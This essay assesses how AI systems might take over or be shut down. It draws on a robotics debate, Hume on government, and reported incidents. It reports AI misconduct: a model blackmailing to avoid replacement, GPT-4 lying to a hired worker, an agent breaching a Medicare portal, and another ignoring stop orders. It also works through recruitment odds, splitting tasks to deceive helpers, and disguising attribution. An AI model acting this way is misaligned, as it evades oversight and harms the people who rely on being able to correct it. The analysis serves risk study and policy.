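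Most operators are more cautious. IEEE Spectrum reported a survey of over 600 operators in which only 14% said they would trust AI to change the configuration of their equipment, and a third said they would trust it to control equipment at all. But operators could change their minds much faster than engineers could build a robot to replace the technician.

Surprisingly few people work inside a data centre once it is finished, though estimates vary a lot. Quartz (2026) collected figures for several American sites, Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the US Chamber of Commerce, and Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, gives the view of Oracle, where he is a senior vice president:

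| Site | Permanent staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas (minimum in the developer's contract) | 57 | Quartz |
| Abilene, Texas (one developer's hiring plan) | over 100 | Quartz |
| Typical US data centre | under 200 | Fortune |
| Meta, Louisiana | about 500 | Quartz |
| Microsoft, La Porte, Indiana | up to 600 | Quartz |
| Typical Oracle AI site | over 1,000 | Pitcock |

Some of these sites are much larger than others, and Oracle was trying to persuade communities that data centres bring jobs. Still, a few hundred people, including electricians, cooling engineers, guards and technicians, can keep a very large number of AI copies running. More than half of the operators in Donnellan and colleagues' survey had trouble finding qualified staff.

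Eventually the chips need replacing. A chip can become worthless to a company with competitors long before it stops working. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an investment manager's view that AI hardware can be worthless in as little as three years, while the software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use. AI systems without competitors could keep using old chips until they broke.

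New chips depend on a long chain of suppliers. According to Van de Graaf, one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and China refines 80–90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths. Globaia, which maps global systems, divides the AI supply chain into 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of those stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Ships, lorries and their crews carry goods between the stages.

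These dependencies would matter on very different timescales. Losing the power grid would stop most AI systems within days, while a lack of repairs would wear them down over months or years. If every chip factory closed, existing chips would keep working, but the AI population would stop growing unless its software became more efficient. People trying to use these dependencies against AI systems would therefore get quick results only by cutting off electricity, which they also need.

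### The debate over self-sufficient AI

Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human died. The work she lists for this includes mining quartz, turning it into chips, putting up buildings and power stations, and finding substitutes when materials run out. At the start of 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten.

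The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks this is far too soon. He and Cotra compared their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

Lee and Cotra disagree first about what limits robots. Lee says robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it, because they lack the human hand's many touch sensors and fine control. Cotra suspects that the larger problem is software, as it was with self-driving cars. If she is right, better software could make existing robots useful quite suddenly. She suggests asking whether engineers could build an excellent hand for $100 million. If they could, the remaining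 problem would be cost, which usually falls as production grows, but otherwise someone would still have to invent the hand.

Robots may also need less dexterity than it seems. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit the robots, for example by fitting bigger knobs.

Lee worries more about reliability. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. His example is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements. When he saw them six years before the debate, they worked well and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. He isn't sure why, but he suspects they needed too much maintenance for a business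 with thin profits.

Starship's food deliveries are only a partial guide, because automating a chip factory would be worth far more. But money doesn't remove every delay. Ten years before the debate, Waymo's self-driving software already handled about 99% of situations correctly, but it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

Scale is a separate problem. Cotra says manufacturers have made thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots and produce about 10,000 a year, though she agrees that these are not yet very useful. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, the total after n years would be:

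robots built = 10,000 × (2^n − 1)

That gives about 10 million robots after ten years and 164 million after fourteen. So Cotra's and Lee's views about scale are closer than their forecasts suggest, if the doubling has already begun. Lee would say it hasn't, because today's robots are not good enough to count.

This estimate depends heavily on how reliable the robots are. If each robot lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, keeping 10 million at work would require 520 million new robots a year, and production wouldn't reach that level until the seventeenth year. Robots that could repair one another would avoid most of this delay, but repairing a worn elbow joint takes the kind of handwork that is difficult for robots.

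Lee's next reason is tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that Grace also mentions. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, because automating the work would be profitable. Cotra adds that more capable AI systems might also learn it themselves by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Google's repair model gives some support to both sides. It learned from records of what technicians did and whether it worked, and it can apply some of what it learned to new kinds of machine. But experts still needed many months to label the faults of each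 new kind.

The profit motive is also weaker for some tasks. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where automation might pay much less. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle these, just as language models learned many kinds of writing at once. Lee expects companies to buy a cheap specialised robot for 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. That would make economic sense for the company but leave AI systems dependent on people. AI systems would be self-sufficient only once every essential task was automated, so the timing depends on the slowest task to automate. This seems the best reason to doubt a ten-year forecast.

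Robots may not be the only way to replace human hands. Cotra thinks very capable AI systems might direct laboratory work that led to tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves from common materials. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a mechanical bird. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere near making something that flies as efficiently as a bird, lands on a branch and heals after an injury. Forecasts for such machines are very uncertain because there is no production trend to extrapolate.

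The underlying disagreement is about how much physical work would speed up with better thinking. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra predicted that AI systems would probably surpass the best human experts at all computer-based work in the early 2030s. She thought they could then use human labour to build robots, and that perhaps within a year or two those robots could do everything needed to make more chips. A later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes the steps before that. She expects that in the next couple of years AI systems will become barely able to continue AI research without people, and that perhaps three years later human researchers would only slow them down.

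Most of her ten-year forecast therefore depends on AI systems first becoming extremely capable. Readers who doubt that they will have little reason to accept the forecast, and those who think they will can still side with Lee, because even a brilliant engineer has to wait for a factory to be built and for tests of whether a new joint wears out.

### How many people would be enough

AI systems could become dangerous long before they stopped needing people. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but she says no one has worked out the number. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time. She asked Lee whether thousands might eventually be enough, if they worked alongside millions of robots and did the odd jobs the robots couldn't. These people would need little training, since an AI system could watch through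 head-mounted cameras and instruct them through earpieces.

Lee thinks the number would be more like tens of millions. Many of the awkward jobs, such as replacing cables on telephone poles or crawling under buildings to connect them, are scattered around the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, somebody has to be near that mine. One worker could look after a hundred machines that each needed that little help if they were all in one factory, but not if they were at a hundred mines on different continents.

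His figure is for sustaining something like a modern economy. A smaller AI population could perhaps manage with a few chips, solar panels and robots that scavenged parts from empty buildings. It could go a long time without the power grid or the mine in Chile. But it would need to run a very capable system on little hardware, and its robots would have to be skilled enough to build and repair other robots before the scavenged parts ran out.

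Lee agrees that the earpiece arrangement could work much sooner than full self-sufficiency. He thinks an AI system could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if enough people were willing, though he hopes they would refuse. So even on his slow forecast, AI systems might be physically able to rule well before they could survive without humans, and whether they ruled would then depend on people's willingness to obey.

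### Ruling people while depending on them

Cotra says AI systems would need to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". But this need protects people only from systems that aim to survive and correctly judge whether they could do so without people. A system that overestimated what its robots could do might kill everyone and then be unable to keep itself running.

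An AI system could take over without being self-sufficient, since people who obeyed it could run the infrastructure that Mueller says it needs. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern the many. He reasoned that the governed always have more force than their governors, so it is "on opinion only that government is founded". He thought this was true even of tyrants, since a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion".

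Hume distinguishes several opinions that support a government. People may think they benefit from it and that no likely alternative would be better. They may also think it has a right to rule, usually because it has ruled for a long time, or that it protects their right to property. He regards fear and the hope of reward as secondary. A tyrant is only one man, so people fear him only because they expect others to obey him, and they expect rewards only from someone who already seems to have authority.

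On this view, an AI system that openly claimed power would start out weak, with no tradition or guards behind it. It would do better to work through authorities that people already obey. A power-station worker who receives a normal instruction from the usual manager has no reason to ask whether an AI system thought of it. The AI system also wouldn't have to recruit the tens of millions of people in the supply chain, because they already work for wages and most of them never learn who uses the electricity or the copper.

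Hume's argument also shows how people could resist. If everyone expected everyone else to stop obeying, an AI government without robots would collapse. But an AI system that controlled much of people's communication could make it harder for them to believe that others would join in. Automated weapons would weaken Hume's argument. He wrote that one man's strength "can reach but a small way", but a system that controlled a million armed drones would not need any guards to agree with it. It would still need people to make the drones until robots could.

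### Recruiting a few helpers

AI systems that avoided open conflict would need to recruit people mainly for unusual jobs, like those the helpers do in Karnofsky's scenario. The systems could offer people money, win them over or threaten them.

AI systems already pay people to work for them. In Anthropic's office shop, Claude could hire staff from Andon Labs by the hour to restock the shelves. In 2026 Andon Labs put another AI agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and the agent hired people to work there. The website RentAHuman, which opened that February, lets AI agents book people for errands, though a *Wired* reporter who signed up found that much of the work was publicity for AI companies. In all these cases, people had set up the arrangement and the jobs were harmless. The cases show that an AI system can act as an employer, but not that it could secretly hire someone for a crime.

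Human criminals have shown that strangers can recruit helpers online. North Korea's agents approached Christina Chapman, an American, over the internet, and she kept dozens of laptops at her home in Arizona. North Korean workers used the laptops to pose as Americans and get jobs at more than 300 companies. The scheme ran for about three years and earned over $17 million before investigators ended it, and in 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. Her job was very close to what Karnofsky's AI systems would need, since she looked after machines for people she dealt with remotely.

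The protests over GPT-4o are the best-known case of an AI system winning people's loyalty. After users protested its removal in August 2025, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. Users campaigned again over its withdrawal from ChatGPT in February 2026, but OpenAI went ahead, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. With hundreds of millions of users, that would still be hundreds of thousands of people. A system looking for human helpers could start with a group like this, though these users risked very little by campaigning.

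There is less evidence about threats. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models from several developers threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The scenario left the models few other options, and the tests can't show whether a real person would have given in. Blackmail fits Hume's account of fear, because the victim fears what other people will do with the secret. It also gives the victim a strong reason to report the blackmailer.

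The risk of being reported affects every kind of recruitment. Suppose an AI system asks people one at a time to help it against humanity. Each person agrees with probability 0.1%, reports the request with probability 1%, and otherwise ignores it. The people who ignore it don't affect which happens first, so the chance of finding an accomplice before anyone reports the system is:

0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.01) ≈ 0.09, or 9%

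These probabilities are invented, and the answer depends on their ratio more than on their size. It changes completely if people don't know whom they are working for. An advertisement for part-time work looking after some computers might attract 5% of the people who saw it, and perhaps 0.1% would report it as a scam:

| Situation | Agree | Report effectively | Accomplice found first |
|---|---|---|---|
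| People know what they are being asked to do | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| As above, but only one report in ten is acted on | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| The AI system contacts only sympathisers | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| People think it is an ordinary job | 5% | 0.1% | 98% |

The difference grows if the system needs several helpers. The chance of finding ten before the first effective report is about 1 in 26 billion in the first situation and 82% in the last. The chance of finding a hundred is only 14% even in the last situation, so a large secret workforce would be hard to assemble however innocent the work appeared.

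The calculation also assumes that the system waits for each answer and that one effective report ends the effort. If the system instead sent 10,000 open requests in an hour, it could expect about ten accomplices and a hundred reports. Its success would depend on whether the accomplices could do anything useful before someone acted on the reports.

Deceiving the helpers has drawbacks too. People who think they have an ordinary job will refuse orders that look criminal, and may go to the police if they discover the truth. The system could divide a suspicious job into harmless parts, so that one person rented a room, another accepted a delivery and a third connected some cables. In an early case of deceiving a helper, in 2023, testers gave GPT-4 the task of getting past a website's check for robots. It asked a freelance worker to solve the check. When the worker jokingly asked if it was a robot,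 it claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker helped.

Banks and cloud companies could make this harder by checking who is behind each account. But these checks confirm only that a real person signed up, and a hired helper who believed the job was legitimate could pass them honestly.

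## Whether people would notice in time and switch the systems off

Catching a suspicious recruiter or account helps only if somebody then stops the AI system behind it. "People can switch it off" sounds like a single action, but it takes at least five steps:

1. Notice that something is wrong.
2. Attribute it, which means working out whether an AI system is responsible, whose it is, and whether a person told it to act.
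3. Decide that stopping the system is worth the disruption.
4. Act, by cutting off the system's power, computers or access.
5. Reach every copy, including any on other people's machines.

The safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend back each other up, so an AI system has to defeat most of them. A shutdown works the other way round, because people have to complete every step. If each step had an independent 80% chance of success, the chance of completing all five would be:

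0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

The 80% is only for illustration, and people can often repeat a step that failed. A fault that nobody notices at first may be obvious a few days later. The Checkpoints for Intervention argument is right that people would probably get several chances, but each delay also gives the AI system more time.

### Noticing

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. It was already 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of what followed from government emails and text messages, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) gives the date of the public announcement:

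| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August (at the latest) | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
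| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI found the breach while searching its old records after the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the company attributed the delay between finding the breach and sending its email to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company should have told the people affected much sooner. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might not have come to light without the email.

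OpenAI had sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it sat for almost 36 hours. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, has said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected software weakness and now take about 10 hours (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). If he is right, checking an inbox once a day is already too slow to respond to a warning before attackers act.

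Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, so the earliest breach was at least three months old. It too had searched its records only after the Hugging Face attack became public, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was using about 7,000 dedicated GPUs to search its records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. How much people notice therefore depends partly on how much developers are willing to spend on these searches.

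Governments are trying to shorten the delays. In November Australia accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review doesn't itself create any duty to report.

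In the United States, a bill called the AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to report security breaches and safety incidents. If a similar rule had applied in Australia, with the seven days counted from when OpenAI recorded the breach, the government would have heard by 19 August, 61 days after the breach instead of 83. The rule would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

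These cases can't show how quickly people would notice an AI system that was trying to take power, because the Medicare agent was looking for statistics and Anthropic's models were taking tests. They also can't show how many other cases went unnoticed, since they include only the ones that somebody caught. A system that was trying to hide would presumably be harder to find, especially if it ran on machines whose records its developer couldn't search.

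On the other hand, a system seeking power would have to do much more than read a few files. Renting servers, moving money and recruiting people all leave traces with companies that have their own reasons to look for fraud. Services Australia rated the impact of the Medicare breach "low", and a more damaging breach would probably have attracted attention sooner.

### Working out who did it

Attribution was easy in the Medicare case because OpenAI wrote to say that its model was responsible. It would be much harder if nobody admitted responsibility. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, in which 50 participants, including analysts and current and former officials, played the US President's senior security advisers. Each exercise began after a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, robots, and water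 and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

The participants' plans depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading. A government could hardly do both at once. An AI system might therefore gain a lot by making its attack look like a rival country's, even if it couldn't conceal the attack itself.

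Participants did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and preparing to disable dangerous robots. These measures are useful because a government can start them before its investigators have finished.

In the second half of each exercise, set a week later, the organisers announced that AI agents had carried out the attack. Real investigators would have to discover that themselves, so the exercises are better evidence of what officials would want to know than of how long they would take to learn it. Many participants thought an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible, but in the organisers' scenario the agents had already spread around the world, which makes that pessimism less informative.

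### Deciding to stop

Once Services Australia had confirmed the weakness, its executives discussed what taking the portal offline would disrupt, then took it down that evening. The decision was fairly easy because the portal's users were mostly researchers and academics, as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains. A hospital that relied on an AI system to check prescriptions and assign beds would find it much harder to switch that system off.

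A simple rule shows why reliance matters. Stopping a system is worthwhile if:

chance that it is dangerous > cost of stopping it ÷ damage that stopping it would prevent

Suppose a dangerous system would do $100 billion of damage. If stopping it costs $100 million, people should act on a 0.1% chance that it is dangerous. If whole industries have come to depend on it and stopping it costs $10 billion, the chance has to be 10% before a shutdown is worthwhile. As dependence on the system grows, warning signs that would have justified a shutdown in its first year may no longer be enough a few years later.

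Reliance can also increase the damage, since a system that runs a power grid can do more harm than one that summarises reports. That would bring the threshold for a shutdown back down. But the company that runs the system loses money and customers if it shuts the system down for a false alarm, while outsiders would suffer most of the damage if the danger were real. The company will therefore tend to wait for more evidence than everyone else would like.

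Switching a system off also becomes more disruptive when people can no longer manage without it. If a firm replaces its schedulers with AI, they find other jobs, and after a few years nobody at the firm may know how to schedule by hand. Participants in the RAND exercises wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, and they worried that they didn't know the side effects of their emergency measures. Governments and companies could reduce the disruption by keeping manual backups and practising with them, but they would have to pay for skills and equipment they might never need.

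The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic are a poor guide to this kind of decision because they mainly interrupted training and tests, which few customers would have noticed.

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who led a study of whether AI could wipe out humanity, argues against shutting AI down as a precaution. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he says that people care a great deal about AI's benefits and shouldn't give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. He was writing about AI in general, with no emergency under way. But early warnings are usually ambiguous, and an operator who received one would have much the same reason to wait.

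### Losing influence without being deceived

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system deceived anyone or tried to take over. Governments and economies serve people as well as they do partly because they need taxpayers, soldiers and workers. As AI systems take over this work, institutions lose some of their reasons to do what people want.

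If a state got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies, a general strike would cost it very little, so it could ignore strikers more safely than a state that relied on income tax. Some oil-rich governments are already in a similar position. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another. Companies that no longer need workers can lobby for laws that favour automation, and AI-written news and entertainment could make those laws seem natural.

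Shutdown would fail at the third step in this scenario, because each decision to replace a person could look harmless. The off switches would still work, but the people authorized to use them would have less and less reason to.

The main reply is that this wouldn't happen if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted. People could ask their systems for advice, learn that they were losing influence, and use their votes and property to protect themselves while these still gave them some power. Ordinary people might even defend their interests better than they do now, since each could have an expert adviser.

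Having capable AI advisers seems a good answer to the worry that people wouldn't notice, but it is less convincing if they notice and can't agree on what to do. Even with excellent advisers, a company that slowed down alone would fall behind, which is the same problem AI developers have with pauses. The answer also depends on most people having capable systems working for them, when the best ones might belong to a few companies and governments. Much therefore depends on whether people can make and enforce agreements, so human coordination would matter even if no AI system were trying to win anything.

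### Acting

Deciding to stop an AI system isn't enough to stop it. In early 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent start deleting her emails in bulk. Fortune (2026) reports that it ignored her repeated instructions to stop and that she had to cut it off herself. It helped that she was watching, had the authority to stop it and had only one agent to deal with.

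Operators can't easily unplug a large AI system, because it runs on many computers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes several attempts to deal with this. One is at OpenAI, where an AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. The staff then have to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

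Under OpenAI's rule, staff pause by default when in doubt, so an agent has to convince them that nothing is wrong. This is harder than creating some doubt, which would be enough if staff needed proof of danger before they could act, but a very persuasive agent might still manage it. OpenAI eventually wants shutdowns in severe cases to happen without any human involvement. That would remove a person whom an agent could mislead, but who might also realise that the monitor was wrong.

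OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though it's easier to design a monitor to catch a known incident than a new one. A monitor at OpenAI also can't watch agents that have moved to machines elsewhere.

Another approach is to block the passwords and other credentials that an agent uses. The software company MuleSoft sells a product for this called Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. MuleSoft claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That may well be true of the credentials MuleSoft manages, but the block wouldn't stop an agent from using others it had stolen.

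The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress had proposed by August 2026, would require leading developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency. Such a law could ensure that a switch exists, but someone would still have to notice the emergency and be willing to use the switch.

### Reaching every copy

Delays in the earlier steps do the most harm if a system is copying itself. Suppose one escaped copy became two after a week, four after two weeks, and so on. After 83 days, the time it took OpenAI to notify the Australian government, the number of copies would be:

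2^(83 ÷ 7) ≈ 3,700

If people then shut down 99% of them, about 37 would be left, and they could grow back to 3,700 in less than seven weeks. The Medicare agent did nothing like this, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had kept any access to the portal. Such growth would also be hard to sustain in secret, because the most capable models need many specialised chips and the copies would have to take over computing power that somebody was paying for.

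Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers an extreme case, in which an AI system has spread or is about to spread around the world and threatens a catastrophe. He assesses three things that the United States might be able to do quickly and without other countries' help:

- **Nuclear explosions in space**, which would send out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer thinks the effect on the AI system is highly uncertain. The pulses would also damage infrastructure that people need, and other countries might respond with nuclear weapons.
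- **Shutting down the internet**. This would do massive economic harm and probably wouldn't be complete. Even if it worked, it would contain the AI system without destroying it.
- **Specialised AI programs** that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. Vermeer considers these relatively more likely to work, but they remain speculative, and people might lose control of them as well.

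He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI system that has already spread worldwide. Governments should therefore focus above all on preventing such a crisis, and should plan together before one happens.

These conclusions are bleak, but they cover only a narrow set of options. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he thinks would probably be better when people know where the AI system is. He also considers a system that might survive without human maintainers, which Lee expects to be decades away. A system that still needed technicians and spare parts would struggle to keep running if people shut down most of its machines and refused to repair the rest. But every country and company that hosted a copy would have to cooperate, including any that found the system useful.

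Changes to the chips themselves might help stop copies of an AI system that nobody had located. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building AI chips that work only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence would then stop a chip even if nobody knew where it was. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank says engineers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries would have to coordinate to put them in all cutting-edge AI chips. Chips sold before then would keep running without a licence, possibly for many years.

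### Whether a failed shutdown would lead to extinction

In a study of human extinction, Vermeer's team of three assumed that an AI system wanted to kill everyone and examined whether it could. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. Even a nuclear war using every existing warhead would probably leave survivors, but the team could not rule out extinction from engineered pandemics or deliberate, extreme warming of the climate.

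They also concluded that an AI system would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without people

People who failed to switch a system off might therefore still prevent extinction, for instance by refusing to help or exposing the plan. But the third requirement makes less sense if the AI system has already taken over, because the system would no longer have to hide from anyone who could stop it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, similarly argues in its reply to RAND that an AI system in control could make people do much of the work and would have no reason to hurry.

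That reply is persuasive if the system's control is secure. RAND's requirements are real obstacles to an AI system that tries to kill everyone while people can still resist, but much weaker obstacles to one that tries only to rule.
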